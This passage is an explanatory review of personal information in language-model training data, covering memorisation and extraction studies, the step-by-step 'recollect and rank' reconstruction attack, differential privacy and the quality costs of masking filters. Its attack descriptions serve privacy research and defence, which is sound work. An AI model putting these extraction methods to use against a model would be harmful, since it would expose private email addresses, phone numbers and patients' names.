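After auditing R&R, Subramani, Ghate and Diab used the tool's 483 correct matches to test memorisation in Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. They prompted each model with up to 80 tokens of the text before a match and generated the continuation by greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step. They counted a match as memorised only if the model reproduced it exactly.

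| Type | Items | 160 million parameters | 1 billion parameters | 6.9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 214 | 2.3% | 12.6% | 19.6% |
| IP address | 127 | 4.7% | 7.9% | 14.2% |
| Phone number without +1 | 61 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Phone number with +1 | 81 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| All | 483 | 2.7% | 8.3% | 13.6% |

The largest model completed 66 items, including 42 email addresses but only six phone numbers. The phone number samples are too small to show a trend, but phone numbers seem harder to memorise.

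R&R had flagged all 483 items, so an R&R filter would have masked every one of them. The experiment therefore shows what models memorise from an unfiltered corpus, not what they memorise from the items a filter misses. A direct test of filtering would be to train the same model on filtered and unfiltered text. The researchers avoided OLMo, another family of open models, because its training corpus, Dolma, is already filtered.

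The paper also scores partial matches by counting the characters that differ. The 6.9-billion-parameter model averaged 0.34 out of 1 when prompted with only ten tokens. That is weak evidence of memorisation, because email addresses resemble one another. For example, bob@gmail.com scores 0.77 against ana@gmail.com.

### Memorised or inferred from the prompt

A model can also complete an email address that it never memorised. If "email:" follows the name Dana Whitlock on a page, dana.whitlock@gmail.com is a reasonable guess. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* measures how much of each address or phone number already appears in the prompt. It tests three multilingual models on text from mC4, the corpus they were trained on.

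The largest of the three models, with 13 billion parameters, completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. On average, the prompt already contained 90% of an address that the model completed correctly and 50% of one that it got wrong. The success rate was close to zero when the prompt contained less than half of the address. Many of the completed phone numbers followed a nearly identical number on the same page, such as a fax number that differed by one or two digits. The models could also complete addresses from text outside their training data if the prompt contained enough clues.

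Some of Pythia's 66 completions may therefore have been guesses, and a filter can't prevent a guess based on a name that it leaves in the text. The models may still have memorised some of the easy addresses, since a model can memorise a predictable string too.

The two studies also found very different overall rates, 19.6% of email addresses for Pythia and 1.08% here. They used different models and corpora, and the Pile includes sources in which the same addresses recur often, such as the emails of the energy company Enron.

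Prompting with the preceding text also favours the attacker. Someone who has the 80 tokens before an address on a public web page can usually read the address itself. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) compares this kind of prompt with ordinary sentences on three open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The models reproduced much less training text when prompted with ordinary sentences. With no prompt, they often reproduced about as much as with the preceding text, but most of it was boilerplate that occurs many times in the corpus. These results cover all kinds of text, so they don't show how often personal information appears.

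### Repetition and missed copies

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested how repetition affects memorisation during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large general corpus. They inserted invented biographies into the corpus between 0 and 256 times each and trained models with 1 or 8 billion parameters. When a biography appeared 16 times in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, an attacker who already had most of it could recover the missing details from the larger model with nearly 100% accuracy. Accuracy was much lower for an attacker who had only the person's name.

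The same number of copies had less effect in a corpus of 500 billion tokens. The finished model no longer retained the biographies when they appeared only in the first quarter of training. An address that appears once in a corpus of trillions of tokens is therefore at much lower risk than one that appears on hundreds of pages.

Fine-tuning datasets are smaller, so a model may memorise a value from fewer copies. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, inserted email addresses and phone numbers into fine-tuning data between 1 and 50 times each. Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B reproduced at least half of them at ten copies, while Gemma 3 1B needed 50. The test prompts used the same wording as the training examples and asked for the missing private value, so an attacker who didn't know that wording would probably recover fewer values.

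A filter can therefore help even when it doesn't catch every copy. Joshi and Smith (2025), in *Randomized Masked Finetuning*, imitated a filter that misses one copy of each address. They took 10,000 Enron emails containing 24,480 different addresses, one of which appeared 879 times, then kept the first copy of each and replaced the others with random lookalikes. Using 16,000 ordinary web prompts, they extracted an average of about 12 addresses from a model fine-tuned on the altered emails, compared with about 75 from one fine-tuned on the originals.

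A pattern-based filter that misses one copy of a piece of personal information will usually miss the others too. If Dana ends every forum post with "dana [at] example.org" and the filter doesn't recognise that format, every copy stays in the corpus, and the model is as likely to memorise the address as if there were no filter. A filter that masks 95% of all addresses could leave every copy of the remaining 5%. A developer could reduce this risk by searching the filtered corpus for unusual strings that still occur many times, and writing new rules for any that turn out to be personal information.

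Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrases of the biographies instead of exact copies. Attackers could still recover personal details, and at high repetition an attack using only a name worked better than it did on the model trained on exact copies. Different wording on each page therefore does not protect the facts that a filter leaves in.

### Adding and removing addresses

An email address can also become easier or harder to extract when other people's addresses enter or leave the training text. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted Enron email addresses, each exactly once. They then gave the model 25,000 ten-token prompts from unrelated web pages and searched its output for the inserted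 addresses.

The researchers built ten datasets containing 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the addresses, and fine-tuned a separate model on each. Going from half of the addresses to all of them raised the number extracted from 57 to 283, about fivefold. Adding the remaining 90% of addresses to the smallest dataset also raised extraction of the addresses already in it more than sevenfold.

These figures come from top-k sampling, which picks each token at random from the 40 most likely, weighted by probability. With greedy decoding, extraction also rose, but not disproportionately.

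The result suggests that filtering out some addresses also makes the remaining ones harder to extract. If a filter caught a random half of the addresses in this dataset, extraction would fall by about 80%.

The researchers then tested removal, using greedy decoding:

1. They prompted the model and recorded every training address that it produced.
2. They deleted those addresses from the dataset and fine-tuned the original GPT-2 XL again.
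3. They gave the new model the same 25,000 prompts. It produced other addresses, which they also deleted.
4. They repeated the process until no new addresses appeared, which took four rounds.

The newly exposed addresses had already been close to extraction, since the first model predicted them more easily than the addresses that were never extracted. Deleting a random 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones. To check that this wasn't variation between training runs, the researchers retrained five models without deleting anything. In all five trials, the models trained after a deletion revealed more unique addresses than these controls.

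The adding experiment suggests that removing addresses protects the remaining ones, but the removal experiment shows that it can expose some of them. The two used different sampling methods, and their results are compatible if removal lowers the total extracted but changes which addresses come out. A filter could therefore reduce extraction overall and still leave a particular person worse off. A developer who tests a model, deletes whatever it leaks and retrains should test again with both the old prompts and new ones. The fourth round found nothing, but it covered only one set of prompts and one decoding method.

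Borkar and colleagues also found that later training can make an email address from earlier training data extractable, which they call assisted memorisation. Of 177 such addresses, all but ten could not be extracted when the researchers removed later text containing the names in those addresses. Pattern-based filters leave names in, so if a filter misses john.mccarthy@example.org in one document, mentions of other people called John in later documents could help make the address extractable.

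These were fine-tuning experiments on one type of personal information. In pretraining, the corpus is far larger and a model has much more time to forget, so the effects may be weaker.

### Personal information in a user's message

A chatbot usually learns to write only the assistant's replies, so a company might assume that it can't reproduce a phone number from a user's message.

Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested this assumption on 26,306 German hospital reports. They fine-tuned models to write a follow-up plan from each report, so patients' names appeared only in the input. They then prompted the models with the 50 tokens before a name, plus the name's first letter.

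Fine-tuning made the models more confident about the names, but its effect on extraction was mixed. For Llama 3.2 1B, the number of correct completions rose from 25 to 91, but they covered only 15 different names before and after. For Llama 3.1 8B, the number fell from 83 to 48. The models completed some names before they had trained on any of the reports, presumably because common names are easy to guess from a first letter. The study is a reason for companies to filter users' messages as well as replies, but it is not strong evidence that names in the input leak often.

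The number of times a name appears in training data is only a rough guide to the risk that a model will reproduce it. In one study, frequency explained less than 24% of the variation in how often Llama 3.2 1B produced a name. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when the researchers raised the learning rate (the size of each training update) about tenfold.

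### Masking and differentially private training

Differential privacy is a guarantee that adding or removing any one training record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. To provide this guarantee, a developer caps each record's influence on every training update and adds random noise. The method needs no patterns because it limits what the model can learn from any record, whatever it contains.

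Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, compared masking with differentially private training. They distinguish three attacks:

- In extraction, the attacker has no training text and tries to make the model produce as much personal information as possible.
- In reconstruction, the attacker has a masked sentence from the training data and tries to recover a hidden value.
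- In inference, the attacker also has a list of candidates that includes the hidden value.

The experiments used GPT-2 Large, fine-tuned on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights with and without each protection. Trained detectors did the masking, so names were masked too. The table includes perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts new text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

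| Measure | No protection | Differential privacy (ε = 8) | Masking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of personal information extracted | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Reconstruction accuracy | 18% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Inference accuracy with 100 candidates | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Detecting whether a sentence was in the training data (0.5 is chance) | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| Perplexity | 9 | 14 | 16 | 16 |

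With masking, the attacker chose the right value from 100 candidates 1% of the time, which is no better than chance. But the zeros for masking are partly a result of the method, because Lukas and colleagues used the same detectors to mask the training text and to find personal information in the model's output. A name that the detectors missed in the training text could appear in the output without being counted. The researchers acknowledge this and cite a test in which a similar detector, not trained on labelled examples, found only 77% of personal information.

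A pattern-based filter would do worse on these judgments because it would leave the names of applicants and witnesses in the text. The score of 0.82 shows that the model still learned a good deal about individual masked sentences.

Both protections raised perplexity above the unprotected model's 9, but that comparison exaggerates the harm to the model. The unprotected model's perplexity also rose, to 14, when the researchers masked the personal information in its output, so most of the increase probably comes from losing the ability to predict names, dates and similar details.

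Differential privacy protects individual records, so it is weaker at protecting information repeated across many of them. If an address appears in 500 emails, removing one email hardly changes what the model can learn about the address. Lukas and colleagues found that personal information occurring twice as often leaked about twice as often. Their differentially private models leaked some Enron email addresses but no phone numbers.

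Noor and colleagues got a better result with ε = 5, extracting none of their inserted addresses and phone numbers from any of four models, even at 50 copies. The formal guarantee for 50 copies is a factor of e^250, which is no real limit, so the models did better in practice than the guarantee required. Only 80 items had 50 copies, so the true extraction rate at that number of copies could still be up to about 4%.

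The main obstacle to using differential privacy on a whole corpus is the loss of model quality. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with a billion parameters trained this way from the start, with ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The model showed no memorisation when prompted with 50-token passages from about a million training samples, whereas every earlier Gemma model had shown some. But it performs only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. It answered 11% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, compared with 40% for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size.

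Google filtered out certain personal information before training VaultGemma with differential privacy. Using both methods makes sense because they fail on different items. Regex filtering is good at removing an address that appears in a standard format on thousands of pages, which differential privacy protects poorly. If a detail appears only once and no pattern matches it, differential privacy can still protect it well.

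### Recovering a masked value

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R.R.*, describe a stronger reconstruction attack, whose name stands for "recollect and rank". The attacker has a masked text and can query a model that its developer fine-tuned on the original. Applied to Dana's message with her name masked, the attack would work like this:

1. The attacker gives the model the whole masked message and asks it to rewrite the message with the gaps filled in. The attacker repeats this about 40 times and uses Presidio to collect every name the model suggests.
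2. The attacker puts each suggested name into the gap and measures how well the model predicts the completed text. The attacker also measures this on the public model that the developer started from, to allow for names that are simply common.
3. The attacker chooses the name with the best combined score.

Unlike Pythia's prompts, this method also uses the text after the gap. The table shows how often the top choice was right across all the types of information the researchers masked, including names, places and dates.

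| Model | Court judgments | Enron emails | Synthetic texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.7% | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.8% | 20.6% | 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.4% | 25.4% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 11.1% | 16.7% | 22.1% |

These rates were about twice those of earlier methods. Some successes may be guesses, since places were easier to recover than people's names, and a model can often infer a large city from the rest of a text. Lukas and colleagues excluded any value that the public model could already predict, so their 18% is a cleaner measure of memorisation.

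Meng and colleagues conclude that "scrubbed training data is not safe", but they tested a masked copy of data that the model had trained on unmasked. This could happen if a company trained a chatbot on its users' full conversations and then published a masked sample for researchers. Someone who only read the sample would not see the masked values, but an attacker who also had access to the chatbot could recover some of them.

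A corpus filter runs before training, so the model learns only from the masked text. An attacker who asks the model to fill the gap in Dana's message can get a placeholder or a guess, but not a value memorised from that message. This is partly why masking reduced reconstruction to 0% in Lukas and colleagues' experiment, though their method of counting also contributed.

Masking a value in one place does not protect it if the same value reaches the model by another route. A filter might mask a person's email address on one page but miss it on another where it is written differently. A company might mask email addresses in its users' conversations, then use those conversations to fine-tune a model that had already memorised one of the addresses during pretraining.

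## What filtering costs in model quality

Filtering can make a model worse as well as safer. False matches overwrite harmless text, and some correct matches remove details a model should know, such as a public helpline number. A model trained on masked text may also write placeholders in its answers, which has caused the most measurable harm in experiments.

### How much text false matches overwrite

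By the audit's estimates, about 8.3 million of R&R's 25.6 million matches in the Pile were false, mostly text mistaken for email and IP addresses. If each false match covers ten tokens, masking them all overwrites 83 million of the Pile's 383 billion tokens, or about 0.02%. Looser patterns overwrite more. By Elazar and colleagues' precision estimates, WIMBD's patterns would make 51 million false matches and overwrite 0.13%. The 2023 patterns for card and social security numbers would add about 0.2%.

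Even those figures are small compared with those for other cleaning steps. One set of quality rules in *Dolma* tagged 15% of the characters in its web text for removal, and another rule tagged 23%. Models trained on the remaining text performed better.

The average hides where the damage falls, though. Suppose that Dolma's web pages had false phone matches at the rate WIMBD showed on C4, and its code files at the rate on The Stack:

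| | Web pages | Code files |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 3.7 billion | 210 million |
| Tokens | 2.5 trillion | 411 billion |
| Real phone numbers matched | 187 million | 17 million |
| False phone matches | 19 million | 176 million |
| Tokens overwritten by false matches | 0.008% | 0.4% |

Code would account for 14% of the tokens but 90% of the false matches. The damage is uneven within code too, because most files contain no ten-digit numbers and a few data files contain thousands. Catalogues, patents, server logs and tables of measurements have the same problem. Subramani, Ghate and Diab mention HTML polygons, lists of coordinates that define a shape on a web page, among the things R&R's rules try to exclude.

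Here is what R&R's patterns and rules would do to four invented lines:

| Original | Filtered |
|---|---|
| `Brake pad 2083899728 in stock` | `Brake pad [PHONE] in stock` |
| `Upgrade from 12.2.1.1 to 12.2.1.4 first` | `Upgrade from [IP] to [IP] first` |
| `MAX_ID = 2147483646` | `MAX_ID = [PHONE]` |
| `npm install remirror/ui@0.7.3` | `npm install remirror/[EMAIL]` |

The upgrade instruction has lost all its content, and the last two lines no longer work as code. A dummy value can be worse than a placeholder here. If a filter like FineWeb's mistook 12.2.1.1 for a public IP address, it would substitute another address, and the model would learn a plausible but wrong version number.

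### Pretraining with and without a filter

The cleanest way to measure how filtering affects model quality is to train the same model twice, on filtered and unfiltered text. *KLUE* (2021), which introduces a set of Korean language tests, reports one such experiment. The researchers used regexes to find 16 types of personal information, including phone numbers, card numbers and web addresses, and replaced them with fake values. This changed 1.2% of their corpus. They then trained two copies of RoBERTa-base, a 110-million-parameter model that learns by filling in hidden words, on the same part of the corpus, one with the replacements and one without.

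| Test | Original text | Filtered text |
|---|---|---|
| Topic classification | 83.4 | 83.4 |
| Sentence similarity | 84.7 | 82.9 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 81.6 | 78.5 |
| Finding names | 84.8 | 85.0 |
| Relations between people, places and organisations | 65.3 | 62.8 |
| Reading comprehension | 62.1 | 62.9 |
| Tracking a dialogue | 47.1 | 46.2 |

Of the 14 measures in the full results, ten fell and four rose. *KLUE* calls the drop "quite minimal", which seems generous for the third row, where the three-point loss is roughly what the developers gained on that test by training on their whole collection instead of one part of it. However, they give a single score for each model, so some of the differences may come from chance in training. Their filter was also unusually broad. By comparison, masking every R&R match in the Pile, true and false, would change about 0.07% of the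 text under the ten-token assumption.

Other evidence from models of this type is mixed. In *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025), training RoBERTa Large on text without direct identifiers lowered its word-prediction score from 0.83 to 0.79 but did not change its results on two classification tasks. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) cites a Swedish study in which replacing identifiers before training a clinical model made almost no difference to its performance on later tasks.

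Nobody appears to have published a comparison like *KLUE*'s for a large model that writes text. *Dolma* comes closest, and its experiments found no difference between deletion and placeholders. They used models with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on at most 150 billion tokens, or about 226 million web pages. At the published match rate, the filter would have changed only 47,000 of those pages, or 4.7 million if the published percentages are really fractions. The models were scored on eight sets of questions covering abilities such as question answering and commonsense reasoning, and those scores would hardly change if a model had lost some part numbers or had started to write "[EMAIL]".

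### Correct matches worth keeping

The US poison control line is (800) 222-1222. A phone filter that matches toll-free area codes would mask it on every page that prints it in this form, and a model trained on those pages might then invent a number when a parent asks for the line. Developers can avoid this by exempting toll-free area codes. This would expose very few private individuals, because businesses and public services hold most toll-free numbers.

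In source code, programmers put an email address in a package's files so that users can report faults. Masking these addresses removes little useful information, since few people ask a chatbot for a maintainer's address. But the addresses appear in fixed places, such as an `author_email` field, so a model trained on thousands of masked ones will tend to put a placeholder there when it writes a new package.

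Another option is to mask only the part that identifies someone. *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (2021), which describes the Korean model HyperCLOVA, reports that its developers kept the domain of each email address, the dialling code of each phone number, and the age and sex encoded in each Korean resident registration number. The model can then still learn which domain belongs to a company. However, the remaining parts are quasi-identifiers, and models learn some of them easily. The largest Pythia model that Subramani, Ghate and Diab tested completed the area code of 20% of phone numbers written without +1, far more often than it completed the whole number. It probably guessed some of those area codes from a place name nearby in the text.

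### Models that write placeholders

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, measured how masking affects a chatbot that has to use personal details. They took medical and legal questions from Reddit and had a language model add invented users and follow-up requests, such as drafting an email to a doctor or finding a nearby clinic. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B separately on these conversations and on a copy masked with Presidio.

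| Measure | Medical, original | Medical, masked | Legal, original | Legal, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 2.37 | 2.47 | 2.25 | 2.37 |
| Word overlap with the reference reply (BLEU) | 25.3 | 24.9 | 27.9 | 25.9 |
| Similarity of meaning to the reference reply | 0.720 | 0.716 | 0.746 | 0.735 |
| Replies without placeholders, on requests that need personal details | 100% | 64.3% | 100% | 84.8% |

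Masking hardly changed the first three measures, but the masked medical model put a placeholder in more than a third of its replies to requests that depended on personal details. A developer who looked only at those three measures would miss this problem. For example, a patient who asks for an email that includes a date of birth gets "[DATE_TIME]" instead of the date. Sometimes the model used the wrong placeholder, writing the one for a person or a date where a hospital's name or address belonged.

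The likely cause is a mismatch between training and use. Where Presidio masked the details in a conversation, the model learned to write a mask in its reply. Real users type real details, which the model has had too little practice copying. Blocking placeholder tokens during generation would keep masks out of replies but would not teach the model to copy. Replacing personal details in the training data with consistent fake values would give it that practice, but Furukawa and Oprea did not test this.

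The failure rate would be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers built these conversations around requests that need personal details. The 100% for the unmasked models means only that their replies contained no placeholders, not that the replies were correct.

Presidio's mistakes added to the damage. It caught every date of birth, but only 13% of what it masked as a date was one. The false matches included ZIP codes and medication quantities, and the dose is one of the worst things to lose from a medical answer. Presidio's recall on locations was 53% when Furukawa and Oprea required the right label and 62% when they accepted any label. The second figure suggests that about 38% of locations stayed in the text, somewhat less than the "nearly half" they report. They give almost identical figures for the medical and legal data, which is odd for such different material. Presidio had perfect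 precision and recall on email addresses.

A pattern-based filter limited to emails and phone numbers would therefore have left the doses unchanged, but it would still have put placeholders in the replies.

### Labels, numbered labels and realistic substitutes

Deußer and colleagues used MuSR, a test of reasoning over long passages, to compare several ways of replacing personal information. They made the replacements in the questions given to GPT-4o mini, not in its training data.

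| Replacement for "London" | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.73 |
| Numbered label, such as `<LOC>-1` | 0.70 |
| Category label, such as `[CITY]` | 0.58 |
| The same marker for everything, such as `[REDACTED]` | 0.52 |

A typical MuSR question mentions about nine different people, places or other entities, for a total of about 67 mentions. With category labels, the model can't tell one person from another. There may be no gap between numbered labels and the original text, since the same model scored 0.70 on the original questions in the paper's main experiment.

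Numbered labels are not enough when the answer depends on the identity of what they replace. In one science question, the masking tool turned the Earth and the Sun into `<LOC>-1` and `<LOC>-2`, and the model could no longer say what causes a solar eclipse. In another question, the tool hid two exchange rates, and the model wrongly answered that the euro had fallen when it had risen. Masking lowered GPT-4o mini's score from 0.80 to 0.32 on RGB, which tests whether a model can combine facts from several documents.

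In *The Empirical Impact of Data Sanitization on Language Models*, Pal, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) replaced names, places, organisations, dates and several other types of information with labels, then fine-tuned two small models, BART and GPT-2, on the masked text. Performance on sentiment analysis and topic classification hardly fell. On SQuAD, where a model has to find the answer to a question in a passage, BART's F1 fell from 74.9% to 57.7% and GPT-2's from 55.8% to 48.7%. Many SQuAD answers are names or dates, which masking had removed.

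The loss in quality therefore depends heavily on which types of personal information a filter covers. In a second experiment, Pal and colleagues masked test questions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 96.9% to 44.6% under full masking, but only to 90.1% when they masked just names, places and organisations.

Pal and colleagues tested every pairing of masked and original text except training on masked text and testing on the original, because they "do not foresee any real-world use-case for it". But a company that masks its training conversations and then serves the public is in that position. An older result suggests the omission matters. *End-to-end pseudonymization of fine-tuned clinical BERT models* describes how Yeniterzi and colleagues trained a detector of personal information on health records with fake identifiers, then ran it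 on records with real ones. Its F1 was 73%, compared with 86% for a detector trained on the original records.

Realistic substitutes should narrow this gap, since the text still reads like ordinary writing. *CuratorKIT* (2026), which describes a toolkit for preparing fine-tuning data, favors them, arguing that a label such as "[PERSON]" damages a document's structure. The toolkit replaces each name with the same fake value throughout a sample and resets these pairings for the next sample.

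The measurements lean the same way without settling it:

- Lothritz and colleagues, whose work the clinical BERT paper also reviews, compared replacement methods on eight tasks. The harm was small overall, and substitutes did best.
- *A pseudonymized corpus of occupational health narratives for clinical entity recognition* tested an existing recogniser on three versions of the same Spanish medical notes. For diseases, its F1 was 85% on the originals, 83% with substitutes and 81% with labels, and the paper says that more experiments are needed.
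- *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving NLP with Anonymized Data* (2023) fine-tuned a summariser on altered text. Its ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with a reference summary, was 36.3 on the originals, 29.1 after masking with spaCy's name finder and 26.3 after language models had chosen the substitutes. Text classification barely changed under any method.

A poorly chosen substitute can thus do more harm than a label. When a text involves several people, the replacements should probably keep them distinct, using either numbers or fake names.

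### Rewriting the text instead

*Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2026) compares masking with having a language model rewrite each document. The researchers generated 5,000 artificial patient records and added 100 more, each containing an invented drug name as its secret and repeated between 1 and 64 times. They then fine-tuned two models, Qwen3.5-4B and gpt-oss-20b, under each method. They measured leakage by how readily each model predicted the invented drug names, and quality by how well it predicted records it had not seen.

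Fine-tuning on the raw records gave the best quality. Differentially private training with ε = 8 leaked much less but lowered quality a lot. Masking with OpenAI's Privacy Filter leaked about as much as no protection, which is unsurprising because drug names aren't in any of the filter's categories. The experiment shows that masking identifiers doesn't protect other facts, but it didn't test how well masking protects the identifiers.

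An instruction to replace any rare detail with a plausible fictional one gave the best balance, keeping quality close to that of the raw records while substantially reducing leakage. The paper used one random seed, and its main comparison ranks the methods, which makes small differences look larger than they are.

Rewriting also introduces errors that a perplexity score may not show. In the paper's example, the rewriting model replaces the invented drug with imatinib, a cancer medicine, in the record of a patient whose only listed problems are high blood pressure and tooth decay. A model trained on that record learns a false connection, whereas a placeholder would at least show that something is missing. Reading the rewritten records is also a poor way to judge how useful they will be for training. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 to grade them, its privacy grades closely tracked the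 measured leakage, but the versions it graded highest for quality tended to produce worse models.

### Fitting the rules to the text

Strict filtering of web text does little harm to model quality. Most useful facts appear on many pages, so a model that misses one copy can learn from another, and a developer with trillions of tokens can drop a page with little loss. A hospital with 5,000 records has neither advantage. Suppose a 300-token medical message contains one date of birth. At Presidio's 13% precision, the filter would mask nearly seven other expressions as dates. If each has three tokens, they make up about 7% of the message, roughly 300 times the average for the Pile. But a model also memorises small datasets more readily, so a developer can't simply relax the rules.

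Dialpad, which sells business phone software, adjusted its rules to its data. Zhang, Paling and colleagues (2024), in *Data Anonymization for Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model Fine-Tuning on Call Transcripts*, began with Google's detection service and made changes in both directions:

- They switched off the categories for dates, times, gender and ethnic group, which produced too many false matches on their calls.
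- They listed the words that the service most often mistook for names, places and organisations, and exempted them.
- They added company and user names from Dialpad's own database, and regexes for words that callers spell out letter by letter.
- They added a regex for three-digit sequences, to catch phone numbers that the transcription had broken up. It would presumably catch some prices and quantities as well.
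- They numbered the labels within each call, so that a transcript still shows who is speaking to whom.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 13,000 masked conversations and 59,000 other samples. The model beat GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on all four of Dialpad's tasks. On classifying the outcome of a call, its F1 was 73.8%, against 68.1% for the next-best model. Masked transcripts are therefore still useful for training. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of masking on quality, because Zhang and colleagues trained no model on the unmasked calls, and the other models were general commercial ones. The test inputs were masked too, so the tests couldn't show whether the model would write labels in place of a real customer's name. Zhang and colleagues also found in practice that keeping some user and company names helps with some tasks.

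Checksums barely reduce recall, but context rules make a filter miss real phone numbers. Whether they are worth using depends on how many false matches they would remove. On web pages like C4's, WIMBD's phone filter, which has a short list of suspicious words, mistakenly overwrites only about 0.008% of tokens, so R&R's longer list can prevent few further errors. For web text, a developer would do better to keep the area code and exchange checks and drop the broadest terms from the longer list. The full list is easier to justify for code, where about fifty times as many tokens are at stake.

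Subramani, Ghate and Diab suggest going further and choosing which detectors to run on each part of a corpus, though they did not try it. By the estimates for Dolma, switching off the phone detector on code files would prevent 90% of the false phone matches but miss 8% of the real numbers that the filter would otherwise find. That 8% is 17 million numbers, so a narrower rule for code is better than none. The filter could mask a phone number only if it has a plus sign and country code, or if a word such as "phone" or "call" comes just before it.
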